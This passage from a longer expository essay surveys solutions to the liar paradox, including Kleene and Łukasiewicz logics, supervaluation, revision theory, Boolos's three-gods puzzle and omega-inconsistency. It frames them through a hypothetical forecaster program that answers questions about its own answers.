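The solutions are the pairs with y = n, which are (0, 0), with neither lamp lit, and (1, 1), with both lit. Classical logic has no solution because it requires exactly one lamp to be lit. Strong Kleene logic rules out (1, 1), and the logic of paradox rules out (0, 0). FDE permits all four pairs, so it has neither excluded middle nor explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logician Nuel Belnap's proposal to use the four values for databases, which may have information that something is so, that it is not so, both or neither.

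Supervaluation, a method introduced by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, keeps the law of excluded middle. To evaluate a compound, we try every way of replacing its undefined parts with yes or no. If the result is always the same, the compound gets that value; otherwise it is undefined. "L or not L" is now yes, although L is still undefined. The earlier question whose equation is v = v or not v also gets yes, at stage 1. Reasoning by cases fails, since "L or not L" is yes while "L and not L" is no. Supervaluation is also not truth-functional, because "L or not L" is yes and "L or L" is undefined, although both join two undefined sentences with "or". No table can therefore describe it, so strictly speaking it is not a many-valued logic.

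| Logic | Value of the liar | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene logic | neither true nor false | excluded middle (step 1) |
| Logic of paradox | both true and false | explosion (step 5) |
| FDE | neither or both | excluded middle and explosion (steps 1 and 5) |
| Supervaluation | neither true nor false | reasoning by cases (step 4) |

For a forecaster that has to explain its answers, Kleene's logic seems the most natural of the four. Its third value describes what happens when a program tries to work out the answer to the liar question, and each yes or no follows from answers at earlier stages. Supervaluation gives more answers, but the forecaster may have to check a huge number of combinations to find them.

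### A robot that can talk about truth

*Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) proposes a Belnap-style four-valued logic for robots that reason about their own knowledge. Every fact starts as unknown, becomes true or false when the robot learns about it, and becomes permanently inconsistent if the robot later learns the opposite. Facts missing from the robot's database are unknown, whereas an ordinary database would treat them as false.

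The robot's language has a truth predicate T, and Majkić requires T applied to a sentence to have the same value as the sentence. The value of a liar sentence λ must then equal its own negation. Negation leaves the value "inconsistent" unchanged, so he gives λ that value and concludes that λ creates no contradiction.

This is correct for λ, but it follows from the choice of negation alone. The value "unknown" or Kleene's "undefined" would work equally well. The robot's makers enter the known paradoxes in advance and fix their value as inconsistent, so the robot does not discover that λ is paradoxical.

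The result also does not show that T works for every sentence in the language. The language has an equivalence sign, ⇔, that gives plain true when its two sides have the same value and plain false otherwise. It also has a constant whose value is always false. We can therefore repeat the construction of λ with "T of this sentence ⇔ false" in place of "not T of this sentence". The new sentence has to satisfy

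v = (v ⇔ false).

If v is false, the right-hand side is true. If v is true, unknown or inconsistent, the right-hand side is false, so none of the four values works. This is the literal liar question from the previous section, and adding more values cannot repair it. Kripke's method avoids it because Kleene's tables cannot express such a comparison. The sign ⇔ does not preserve the order. Comparing an unknown sentence with false gives false, but if the sentence later turns out to be false, that answer has to change to true.

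### Why the forecaster cannot always explain its silence

Majkić's robot relies on its makers to label the paradoxes. Ideally, the forecaster would find undefined questions itself, and sometimes it can. If there are finitely many questions and it can check all the ordinary facts they involve, it can run through Kripke's stages until nothing changes. Any question still open at that point is undefined. The liar question on its own takes only one stage.

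In general, though, this is impossible. Part of the reason is that Kripke's first stage settles every arithmetical question at once, including whether any given program halts, and no forecaster that is itself a program can do that. But the difficulty remains even if every ordinary fact is easy to check. Take any program p and consider this endless series of questions:

- Question 0: "Does p halt within 0 steps, or will you answer yes to question 1?"
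- Question 1: "Does p halt within 1 step, or will you answer yes to question 2?"
- Question 2: "Does p halt within 2 steps, or will you answer yes to question 3?"

and so on. The forecaster can check the first half of each question by running p for a limited time. Suppose that p halts at step 5. Then question 5 gets a yes at stage 1, question 4 gets a yes at stage 2, and question 0 gets a yes at stage 6. If p never halts, each question waits for the next one and none of them ever settles.

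Question 0 is therefore undefined exactly when p runs forever. A forecaster that could always detect undefined questions could determine whether any given program halts, and by the halting argument no program can do this.

So a forecaster that works through the stages can avoid ever giving a wrong answer, and it will eventually answer every question in the series that has an answer. But while it is still working on question 0, its work so far doesn't show whether the next stage will give a yes or the question will never get an answer. A time limit would not help, because p might halt just after it, and the forecaster would have declared a question undefined when the answer was yes.

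The forecaster could still announce "undefined" for questions that it can prove are undefined, such as the liar question. But "undefined" would then be another possible output, and people could ask whether the forecaster will print it. *On Languages That Contain Their Own Ungroundedness Predicate* (Wintein, 2011) studies languages that can describe their own sentences as ungrounded, under a condition that excludes sentences like "this sentence is ungrounded".

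## Questions about declining to answer

Suppose the forecaster has a third response, "decline", and the person asking can see it. We can then ask "Will you answer no, or decline to answer?", which we call the declining question.

| Response | Correct answer, given that response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | a wrong answer |
| no | yes | a wrong answer |
| decline | yes | no wrong answer, but no correct one either |

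The forecaster can avoid a wrong answer only by declining. Once it declines, the correct answer is yes, which any bystander can give but the forecaster has missed.

Kleene's "undefined" avoided this difficulty because an observer cannot tell from a forecaster's silence alone that it will never answer. A printed "decline", however, is an ordinary event, so the question of whether it happened has a yes-or-no answer.

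### The strengthened liar

The declining question corresponds to a sentence about truth that philosophers call the strengthened liar. Let S be the sentence "S is not true". If we call S undefined, as we might the ordinary liar, then S is not true. But that is what S states, so S is true. With three truth values, "S is not true" means the same as "S is false or undefined".

Giving up the law of excluded middle is not enough to stop the argument, because a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy never uses it. Let S be the sentence "S is not true", and suppose that S is true. Then S is not true, which is a contradiction, so S is not true. But that is S itself, so S is true. Anyone who relies on Kleene's logic must also reject the step from "this assumption leads to a contradiction" to "this assumption is false", because the assumption might be undefined.

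S is a more serious problem for a theory of truth than the declining question is for a forecaster, because a theory that calls S "not true" has asserted S and so contradicts itself, while a forecaster that declines has asserted nothing.

Logicians use the term "revenge" for this pattern, in which a notion introduced to solve one paradox is used to build another. Adding a fourth value does not prevent it. The forecaster with a yes lamp and a no lamp can light either, both or neither. Suppose it is asked, "Will you do anything other than light the yes lamp alone?" If it lights the yes lamp alone, the correct answer is no. If it does anything else, the correct answer is yes, which it should have given by lighting the yes lamp alone. Graham Priest, who accepts that some sentences are both true and false, could reply that a forecaster with both lamps lit has at least said yes. But then we need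 a way to describe an answer that is only yes, and philosophers dispute whether his theory can provide one.

Adding a fifth response, such as a purple lamp for paradoxes, would not help. The questioner could ask the same question, because "anything other than" already covers the new lamp. The question relies on an operation without a fixed point, and such an operation exists for every set of two or more values.

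### Gods who cannot reply

Boolos's puzzle about three gods, often called the hardest logic puzzle ever, is a useful model of answerers who face questions about their own answers. The solver must find out which god is True, which is False and which is Random by asking three yes-or-no questions, each put to a single god. The gods reply "da" or "ja".

Rabern and Rabern remove most of the difficulty with one device. To find the answer to a question q, we ask "If I asked you q, would you say 'ja'?" Suppose that "ja" means yes and that the correct answer to q is yes. True would say "ja" to q, and he truthfully reports this with "ja". False would say "da" to q, so the truthful reply to our question is "da", and he lies by saying "ja". Both also reply "ja" if "ja" means no. A reply of "ja" from True or False always means that the correct answer to q is yes.

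The same device can turn a liar question into one that neither god can answer. False normally needs v = not f(v), so he can answer the plain liar question. When we ask what he would say, his two lies cancel, and he needs v = f(v), just as True does.

In Boolos's version, Random flips a coin to decide whether to speak truly or to lie. Rabern and Rabern point out that he will therefore always answer no to "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?", because no is true when he is being truthful and false when he is lying. At any moment he behaves like one of the other two gods, so we can silence him too. Rabern and Rabern use this to solve Boolos's puzzle in two questions. The response to the first, which is "ja", "da" or an exploding head, identifies god B, and a second question to B identifies the others. The first question has to refer to itself by name, because "this question" inside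 the quotation would refer only to the inner question.

They also propose a version in which Random's coin chooses between the words "da" and "ja", so Random answers every question, whatever it means. The philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano found a solution to this version that also takes two questions. Wintein (2012) gives a formal account of it in *Playing with Truth*.

For simplicity, we assume that the gods answer in English and that True and False cannot predict Random's coin. We ask A whether he and B would give the same answer if asked whether Lisbon is south of Oxford.

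- If B is Random, A does not know what B would answer, so he stays silent.
- If A is True and B is False, they would answer differently, so A says no.
- If A is False and B is True, they would again answer differently, and A lies by saying yes.
- If A is Random, he says yes or no by chance.

If A is silent, B is Random. If A says yes or no, B is not Random. Either way, we know of a god who is not Random, and we ask him the same question about himself and C. If he is silent, C is Random, and we can use the first reply to tell A and B apart. If he says yes or no, we can identify all three gods directly.

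A is silent here because he lacks knowledge. Wintein models this by adding a predicate for what True and False know, and a third answer that they give when they know neither a sentence nor its negation. If True and False can predict how Random's coin will land, they are no longer silent for this reason, so Uzquiano uses self-reference instead. He asks A a question that becomes a liar question exactly when B is Random and is otherwise equivalent to asking whether A is False. The replies then distinguish the cases as before.

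### How much a silence reveals

If each question has k distinguishable responses, n questions can separate at most kⁿ cases. When observable silence counts as a third response, two questions can separate up to nine cases, more than the six possible orders of the gods. This makes a two-question solution possible but does not guarantee one, because Random's replies can use up some of the nine outcomes without separating any cases.

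Uzquiano also proposed a harder puzzle, in which Random throws a three-sided die to decide whether to say "da", say "ja" or stay silent. Wheeler and Barahona (2012) argue in *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions* that no strategy can guarantee a solution to this version in two questions.

1. We put our first question to some god, whom we can call A. He may be Random, and then he may give any of the three responses, whatever the order of the other two gods. So both orders in which A is Random survive every response.
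2. In the other four orders, A is True or False. These four orders share three responses, so at least two of them lead to the same one.
3. That response leaves at least four orders. The second question has only three responses, so it cannot separate them.

Put in terms of information, four equally likely orders amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, while a three-way response supplies at most 1.585 bits.

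Wheeler and Barahona solve the puzzle in three questions by asking about Lisbon again. They need the third question only when the first two both go unanswered. They then make the puzzle harder by replacing False with Devious, who lies when he is certain he can and otherwise behaves like Random. The table shows how many of the six orders remain after A replies to the first question about Lisbon.

| A's reply | Random always answers | Random may stay silent | Devious replaces False |
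|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| no | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| silence | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In the first column, silence is the most useful reply because it proves that A is not Random. In the second, Random can also stay silent, which makes silence the least useful reply. In the third, Devious also responds at random when he cannot lie, and every reply leaves four possible orders, though three questions are still enough. Similarly, if a forecaster declines only when it has no correct answer to give, we learn something from each refusal. If it guesses in such cases, we learn less from both its answers and its refusals.

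Wintein disputes the lower bound, arguing that it depends on one view of what it means to answer a self-referential question truly or falsely. He proposes another view, on which two questions are enough. The counting argument allows this because step 2 assumes only three responses. For example, True might react differently to the liar question, which no answer fits, than to the truth-teller question, which either answer fits. If True and False had a fourth response that Random never gave, the four orders in step 2 could all lead to different responses, and no response would have to leave more than three orders possible.

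Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga hold that every god must always answer. They cite Boolos's remark that we could hardly reason about alternative possibilities without the law of excluded middle, and conclude that a solution must not rely on questions that some gods cannot answer. Each question then has two outcomes, and the puzzle needs three questions. This is a fair reading of the rules, but it deals with unanswerable questions only by excluding them.

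### When True should stay silent

Wintein notices that the reasoning behind exploding heads also seems to rule out True staying silent on the liar question. If he stays silent, the correct answer is no, so he should say no.

Wintein blocks this argument by restricting when True answers. True gives the correct answer, yes or no, unless he would contradict himself by doing so. He therefore stays silent on the liar question, even though its correct answer, given his silence, is no. By the same rule, he should also stay silent on the declining question, although its correct answer is then yes.

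Wintein's formal model has two stages. The first uses Kripke's construction to sort sentences into true, false and ungrounded, with no mention of silence. The second makes True silent on exactly the ungrounded sentences, then lets him answer questions about his silence truthfully. So True can correctly report that he stays silent on the liar question, which a forecaster limited to Kripke's construction cannot do.

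This works because True's second-stage answer reports a silence from the first stage. If a question mentions True's silence in reply to that same question, the two stages cannot be separated. Wintein's model therefore excludes self-referential questions that mention silence, and his own example of an excluded question is in effect the declining question. The model also leaves True silent on the truth-teller question, where either answer would be true. Wintein presents both as limitations he hopes to overcome.

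### Ranking the forecasters

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by sorting languages into levels, so that truth in one language is defined in a stronger language above it. We can rank forecasters in the same way. A forecaster of rank 0 answers only questions that have nothing to do with forecasters, such as whether seven is prime. A forecaster of rank 1 also answers questions about forecasters of rank 0, and so on. We may not ask any forecaster the declining question, because it would have to answer about itself. But we can ask a forecaster of rank 1 whether a forecaster of rank 0 will decline a given question, and this has an ordinary correct answer.

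The hierarchy's obvious drawback is that no forecaster can predict itself. It also has no place for questions about all the forecasters at once. "Will any forecaster, of any rank, answer no to this?" would need a forecaster above every rank, which doesn't exist. Tarski's hierarchy has the same problem with the phrase "true at some level", which brings the paradox back if we allow it. Its defenders have to say that the phrase is impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes explaining why as a problem for all hierarchical views. Kripke's example of two people who each vouch for everything the other says shows that ranks can also exclude harmless questions.

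Most modern followers of Tarski allow liar sentences but do not apply the principles of truth to them. A forecaster could likewise accept questions about itself, on the understanding that its answers to them may be wrong. We would then want as few such exceptions as possible. Paul Horwich similarly proposed accepting every instance of the T-schema except those that cause trouble, and giving a rule for identifying the exceptions. Vann McGee proved that there are uncountably many ways to accept as many instances as consistency allows, and that no program can list the accepted instances for any of them. Any rule a program can follow will therefore either exclude some instances unnecessarily or let in a contradiction.

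### Leaving "undefined" out of the language

Another reply is that the language cannot express "undefined". Kleene's logic partly supports this. If L is the ordinary liar, "L is true", "L is false" and "L is neither true nor false" are all undefined. The strengthened liar, S, then causes no contradiction, because "S is not true" never becomes true.

The drawback is that people who hold this view cannot state their solution in their own language. They want to say that the liar sentence is not true, but in their language that claim is undefined. Some philosophers, including McGee and Scott Soames, have in effect accepted this, on the grounds that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact that the truth predicate does not have to express.

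Hartry Field instead adds operators such as "determinately", so we can say that the liar is not determinately true. But then we can form the sentence "This sentence is not determinately true", and we need a stronger operator to describe its status. Field's theory has infinitely many of these operators, which let us describe more and more sentences, but the series somewhat resembles Tarski's hierarchy.

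This reply may work for theories of truth, but it isn't available to a forecaster that is a program and prints "decline". The diagonal lemma lets us express the declining question, like the liar question, as a question about whole numbers. We could exclude the declining question only by disallowing arithmetical questions or by never letting the forecaster print "decline".

### Letting the answer alternate

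Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory of truth uses the answer equation as a rule for revising guesses, rather than solving it for a fixed point. We start with any guess v₀ and calculate v₁ = f(v₀), then v₂ = f(v₁), and so on.

| Question | Starting guess | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| "Is 7 a prime number?" | no | yes, yes, yes, … |
| Truth-teller question | no | no, no, no, … |
| Liar question | no | yes, no, yes, … |
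| Declining question | decline | yes, no, yes, … |

From the first revision onwards, the declining question behaves like the liar question, and the value "decline" never appears again. Revision theory therefore needs no new value for the strengthened liar. It also distinguishes the liar question, whose value never settles, from the truth-teller question, which keeps whatever value we guessed. Kripke's least fixed point, by contrast, leaves both undefined.

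Ghosh and colleagues assign final values to such sequences based on which answers keep recurring. When the liar starts from yes or no, both answers keep recurring, so its final value is ½. This ½ summarises the alternation, and a forecaster working through the stages never has it as an answer.

Revision also needs a rule for continuing after all the finite stages, because some sentences about truth settle only after infinitely many revisions. If a sentence's value keeps alternating, there is no last value to continue from. In a related process for a simpler riddle, about one brother who tells the truth and one who lies, Wintein keeps a value if it has stopped changing and otherwise uses a default.

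The main difficulty for a forecaster is that someone is waiting for an answer. The theory describes how the forecaster's guesses would change, but any guess it gives to the liar question is wrong. It could instead print "unstable", which would accurately describe the sequence of guesses for that question. But "unstable" would then be another response, like "decline". If we ask "Will you give any response other than yes?" and the forecaster prints "unstable", the correct answer is yes.

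## A continuum of truth values

We can let the forecaster answer with any number from 0 to 1, instead of adding just one value between no and yes. 0 means completely false, 1 means completely true, and a number in between is a degree of truth. The number describes the sentence itself, unlike a credence, which describes the forecaster's confidence in it.

A sentence containing a vague word can be partly true. "Box A is small" might be true to degree 0.6 and "box B is small" to degree 0.8. People may disagree about the numbers, but if B is smaller than A, anyone who calls A small must call B small too.

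### Łukasiewicz logic

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a three-valued logic in 1920, hoping to explain the notion of possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this did not succeed. The version for degrees of truth uses every number from 0 to 1 as truth values. Its rules are as follows, where P has the value x and Q has the value y.

| Compound | Value |
|---|---|
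| not P | 1 − x |
| P and Q (weak) | the smaller of x and y |
| P or Q (weak) | the larger of x and y |
| P and Q (strong) | max(0, x + y − 1) |
| P or Q (strong) | min(1, x + y) |
| if P then Q | min(1, 1 − x + y) |
| P if and only if Q | 1 − \|x − y\| |

The negation and the weak connectives are the same as Kleene's. Strong "or" adds the two values and caps the sum at 1, so joining a half-true sentence to itself gives a completely true one.

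"If P then Q" has the value 1 when Q is at least as true as P, and otherwise its value is 1 minus the difference between them. "If A is small, then B is small" has the value 1, while "if B is small, then A is small" has the value 0.8. "If P then P" always has the value 1, whereas Kleene's tables leave it undefined when P is undefined. Similarly, if "P is true" always has the same value as P, then the T-schema, "P is true if and only if P", has the value 1 for every P, including the liar.

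The liar's equation is now v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2. Kehagias and Ezerides prove in *Computation of Fuzzy Truth Values for The Liar and Related Self-Referential Systems* that if a language has only negation and the weak connectives, we can give every sentence in a self-referential system the value 1/2 without conflict. Only the strong connectives and the conditional make other values necessary.

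### Why finitely many values fail

Let P be the sentence "not (P or P or … or P)", with k copies of P inside the brackets and strong "or" between them. Its equation is

v = 1 − min(1, kv).

If kv were 1 or more, the right-hand side would be 0, so v and kv would both be 0, a contradiction. Therefore kv is below 1, and the equation becomes v = 1 − kv, whose only solution is v = 1/(k + 1).

For k = 1, P is the ordinary liar, and the solution is 1/2. For k = 2 the solution is 1/3, which is not among the three values 0, 1/2 and 1. The four values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 include 1/3 but omit 1/2. In general, if we use n evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the smallest one above 0 is 1/(n − 1). The solution for k = n − 1 is 1/n, which lies between 0 and that value, so no finite set of evenly spaced values contains the solution for every k.

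Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, credits the general result to a 1954 paper by Moh Shaw-Kwei, who used Curry's paradox, a relative of the liar. In classical logic, we can use the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 7 is even" to prove that 7 is even. The proof relies on contraction, the step from "if P, then if P, then Q" to "if P, then Q". This step is invalid in Łukasiewicz logic, because when P is 1/2 and Q is 0, the longer conditional has the value 1 but the shorter one has only 1/2. The Curry sentence gets the value 1/2, so the proof that 7 is even fails at this step.

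With finitely many values, a weaker form of contraction returns. If there are n + 1 values, any sentence that is not completely true has a value at least 1/n below 1. If P is such a sentence, a chain of n conditionals, "if P, then if P, … then 7 is even", has the value 1, so adding another "if P" doesn't change the value. Shaw-Kwei's paradox uses a sentence equivalent to such a chain in which P is the sentence itself. With k conditionals, its value v satisfies v = min(1, k(1 − v)), so v = k/(k + 1). This is 1 minus the corresponding value in the previous family, 1/(k + 1).

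### Brouwer's theorem

When truth values can be any number from 0 to 1, we no longer need to check the sentences one by one. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from the n-dimensional cube [0, 1]ⁿ to itself has a fixed point. For one sentence, the cube is the interval [0, 1], and the proof is short.

1. Let f be continuous, with values between 0 and 1, and let g(v) = f(v) − v.
2. Since f(0) is at least 0, g(0) is at least 0.
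3. Since f(1) is at most 1, g(1) is at most 0.
4. A continuous function cannot get from one side of 0 to the other without passing through 0, so g(v) = 0 for some v. There f(v) = v.

We treat the values of n sentences that refer to one another as a single point (v₁, …, vₙ) in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. Calculating each sentence's value from this point gives another point in the cube. The connectives are continuous, so this calculation is too, and by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some point unchanged. The coordinates of that point are correct values for all the sentences at once. This holds however the sentences refer to one another.

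The theorem doesn't cover infinitely many sentences, although some of those cases are easy. A commenter on *Infinitesimally False*, an essay co-written by the researcher Abram Demski, points out that we can solve Yablo's endless list by giving every sentence on it the value 1/2.

### Finding the answer

Knowing that a fixed point exists does not tell the forecaster what it is. The obvious method is to guess a value, calculate what the correct answer would be, and use that as the next guess. For v = 1 − min(1, 2v), a first guess of 0.3 gives

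0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The guesses start close to the correct answer, 1/3, and move away from it, because each step doubles the error. Taking the average of each guess and the value calculated from it works much better:

0.3, 0.35, 0.325, 0.3375, 0.33125, …

Here each step halves the error and changes its sign, so the guesses converge to 1/3. But simple averaging fails for larger k. When k = 3 the answer is 1/4, but a first guess of 0.3 leads to 0.2, then back to 0.3, and the guesses alternate forever. The forecaster needs to take smaller steps as k grows.

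For a single sentence, the forecaster can find a fixed point more reliably by repeatedly halving the interval, as the proof above suggests. If f(1/2) is below 1/2, there is a fixed point between 0 and 1/2, and if f(1/2) is above 1/2, there is one between 1/2 and 1. Ten halvings locate a fixed point to within a thousandth.

### Chaotic sentences

In *Self-Reference and Chaos in Fuzzy Logic* (1993), the philosopher Patrick Grim studies what happens without averaging. He treats each guess as a step in the reasoning of an ideal reasoner with unlimited time. He uses a common fuzzy-logic convention, which he admits is open to question, in which "very" squares a value and "fairly" takes its square root.

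| Sentence | Next value | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | 1 − v | alternates between v and 1 − v |
| "This sentence is fairly false" | √(1 − v) | approaches 0.618 from any guess strictly between 0 and 1 |
| "This sentence is very false" | (1 − v)² | ends up alternating between 0 and 1, unless the guess is exactly 0.382 |
| "This sentence is fairly true" | √v | rises towards 1, unless the guess is 0 |
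| "This sentence is very true" | v² | falls towards 0, unless the guess is 1 |
| "This sentence is true if and only if it is false" | 1 − \|1 − 2v\| | chaotic |

Grim calls the last sentence the Chaotic Liar. Its rule doubles any value up to 1/2 and replaces any higher value with twice its distance from 1. Two starting guesses that differ by only 0.001 soon lead to very different values.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
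|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.744 | 0.976 | 0.096 | 0.384 |
| Guess 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

This sensitivity to the first guess is one of three conditions in the definition of chaos that Grim uses. The second is that every interval, however small, contains guesses that eventually lead into any other interval. The third is that there are guesses arbitrarily close to every number whose values repeat in a cycle. For example, 0.4 leads to 0.8 and back to 0.4, while 2/7 leads to 4/7, then 6/7, then 2/7 again.

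An ordinary computer doesn't show the chaos because it stores each value with a limited number of binary digits. Each doubling uses up one digit, so the computed sequence reaches 0 and stays there. Grim compensated by adding a little randomness to his graphs.

The Chaotic Liar nevertheless has two correct answers, 2/3 and 0. Averaging finds 2/3 from any starting guess above 0. The answer 0 matches the classical reading, on which "This sentence is true if and only if it is false" is false, so even a forecaster limited to yes and no can answer it.

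Pairs of sentences can behave in the same way. One of Grim's pairs is "X is true if and only if Y is" and "Y is true if and only if X is very false", where X and Y are the sentences themselves. Starting both at 0.25, he plotted the successive pairs of values, which gathered in a five-sided region. The pair has a classical solution in which X is false and Y is true, but small errors near this solution grow, so the sequence does not settle there. Grim was not trying to solve the paradoxes, and he expected fuzzy logic to be as vulnerable to strengthened liars as other logics.

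### The sharp questions that continuity excludes

The simplest strengthened liar for degrees of truth is "This sentence has a value below 1." No value v works, because the sentence should have value 1 if v is below 1 and value 0 if v is 1. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because of this jump. Łukasiewicz logic avoids the problem only because its connectives cannot express "has a value below 1".

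Continuous functions can come as close as we like to a perfectly sharp test of whether a sentence's value v is 1. The chain of k conditionals from Shaw-Kwei's paradox has the value min(1, k(1 − v)), which is 0 when v is 1 and reaches 1 when v falls to 1 − 1/k. If k is 99, the self-referential sentence has the value 0.99. Larger values of k make the test sharper and push the solution closer to 1, but there is no solution for the perfectly sharp test.

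Sentences can also mention exact values if we treat having a value as a matter of degree. Grim gives "P has the value w" the value 1 − |v − w|, where v is P's actual value. "This sentence has the value 0" then becomes the ordinary liar and gets 1/2. But this replaces "has the value 0" with something like "has a value close to 0", which may not be what the questioner meant.

### How quantifiers bring the problem back

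The words "some" and "every" can recreate the sharp test from continuous parts. In Łukasiewicz logic, the value of "for every number n, A(n)" is the greatest value that is no higher than any of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. The value of "for some number n, A(n)" is the least value that is no lower than any of them. If A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on have the values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, then "for some number n, A(n)" has the value 1, although no individual A(n) does.

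Let R be the sentence "For some k, the sentence Cₖ is true", where Cₖ is the chain "if R, then if R, … then 7 is even" with k conditionals. Arithmetic can describe how to write the chains, and the truth predicate lets one sentence refer to all of them. If R has the value r, then Cₖ has the value min(1, k(1 − r)).

- If r = 1, every Cₖ has the value 0, so R should have the value 0.
- If r is below 1, Cₖ reaches the value 1 once k is large enough, so R should have the value 1.

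No value of r works. Each Cₖ depends continuously on r, but "for some k" combines them into the test for a value below 1, which is not continuous.

Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models*, considered replacing these quantifiers with infinite versions of strong "or" and strong "and". They found that the resulting models are inconsistent with transparent truth, under which "P is true" and P are interchangeable. R shows why, because adding up the values of all the chains still gives 0 when r is 1, and more than enough to reach 1 otherwise.

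### Omega-inconsistency

R does not make the theory contradict itself, but Restall (1995) shows in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* that the theory is omega-inconsistent. This means that, for some formula A, the theory proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on for every number, and also proves that some number does not satisfy A. These claims do not yield a contradiction in any finite proof, but they cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers.

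Bacon derives the defect as follows.

1. By the definition of R, if R, then for some k, Cₖ.
2. So for some k, if R then Cₖ.
3. "If R then Cₖ" is the same sentence as Cₖ₊₁. So some chain is true, and that is what R states. The theory has therefore proved R.
4. Given R, we can remove the conditionals from any particular chain one at a time until only "7 is even" is left. The theory therefore proves "not C₁", "not C₂", and so on.

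The theory entails that some chain is true but rules out every chain that anyone could write down. A forecaster that relied on it would report that a suitable k exists but reject every k we suggested.

The proof that the theory is still consistent uses Brouwer's theorem. *Minutes* (Clemens, 2008), a record of a seminar at the University of Connecticut, sketches the argument from *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson, 2000). A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many instances of the T-schema, say those for ψ₁ to ψₙ. In a model with the ordinary numbers, "ψᵢ is true" can be given some value xᵢ for each i, and "is true" the value 0 for every other sentence. The values of ψ₁ to ψₙ then depend continuously on x₁ to xₙ, so by Brouwer's theorem some choice of x₁ to xₙ gives each ψᵢ the value xᵢ. All n instances hold for that choice, so they cannot lead to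 a contradiction.

Hájek and colleagues also found that the theory becomes inconsistent if we add general laws about how truth interacts with the connectives, such as "a conditional is true if and only if the truth of its first part implies the truth of its second part". The theory already proves every instance of this law for sentences we can write down, but the general law also covers the chain that supposedly makes R true. Since the theory proves R, the law implies that adding another "if R" to a chain never makes it truer. C₁ is false, so by induction every chain is false, and the theory therefore proves "not R" as well as R.

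### Does omega-inconsistency matter?

Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, argue that it disqualifies a theory of truth. Since no ordinary number can satisfy the theory's claims about R, every model of it contains extra, infinitely large "numbers". Numbers also encode sentences, so the truth predicate has to apply to codes that don't belong to any real sentence. Adding a word for "true" should not change what the numbers are, but in this theory it does. They also object that the general laws about connectives fail.

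Shunsuke Yatabe has defended such theories. He connects omega-inconsistency with co-induction, a method computer scientists use to define endless objects such as data streams, and holds that rejecting one means rejecting the other. Barrio and Da Re reply that co-induction does not require the extra numbers. One of their examples is a sentence equivalent to the endless series of claims that it is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on. This endless version of the truth-teller is compatible with the ordinary numbers.

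*Infinitesimally False* responds by adding still more truth values. It allows infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number, and it lets quantifiers range only up to some infinitely large number N. R then amounts to its longest chain, so its equation is r = N(1 − r). The solution is

r = N/(N + 1) = 1 − 1/(N + 1),

which falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal amount. This is the same solution as for a finite chain, with N in place of k.

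The essay suggests this without proving that the whole theory is consistent. It also raises a serious doubt that, if quantifiers stop at N, the theory may describe fewer numbers than ordinary arithmetic does. There might then be a series of theories, each able to define truth only for smaller theories, which would bring back something like Tarski's hierarchy.

### Field's conditional

In *Saving Truth from Paradox*, Hartry Field thought that Łukasiewicz logic without quantifiers was in some ways the most successful theory he had examined up to that point. Because of the trouble with quantifiers, he built a different theory on Kripke's construction. This theory uses the values 0, 1/2 and 1 and revises conditionals in stages.

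At stage 0, every conditional has the value 1/2, and Kripke's method settles whatever it can about the other sentences. At the next stage, "if P then Q" gets 1 if P's value was no higher than Q's at the previous stage, and 0 otherwise. Kripke's method then runs again with the new values, and so on. After infinitely many stages, a conditional gets 1 if P's value has stayed no higher than Q's from some stage onwards, 0 if it has stayed higher from some stage onwards, and 1/2 otherwise. The process then continues, and a sentence's final value is 1 or 0 if it settles permanently on that value, and 1/2 otherwise.

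We can follow R and its first three chains through this process.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | First infinite stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₃ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At each finite stage after stage 0, the longer chains still have the value 1, so R does too. By the first infinite stage, every chain has dropped to 0, and so has R. The chains and R all return to 1 at the next stage, and the pattern repeats. R never settles, so its final value is 1/2, and the theory needs no numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

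Step 2 of Bacon's derivation fails for this conditional. Bacon considers the step unusual and distinctive of Łukasiewicz logic. He identifies two strong logics that also avoid it, but he does not show that either can support a truth predicate. Field's conditional is weaker than both of these logics.

*Infinitesimally False* objects to the complexity of Field's theory, and that complexity matters even more for a forecaster, because no program can run through infinitely many stages and then continue. A second objection follows a general strategy against theories of truth that Rossi (2019) describes, which is to find a notion that a theory's semantics defines but the theory cannot express. In Field's case, one such notion is "settles permanently on 1". Field can answer that the stages are only a model, which shows that his rules of inference are safe but not what truth is. That is a reasonable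 defence of the rules, but it doesn't explain what the value 1/2 means.

### Is truth itself vague?

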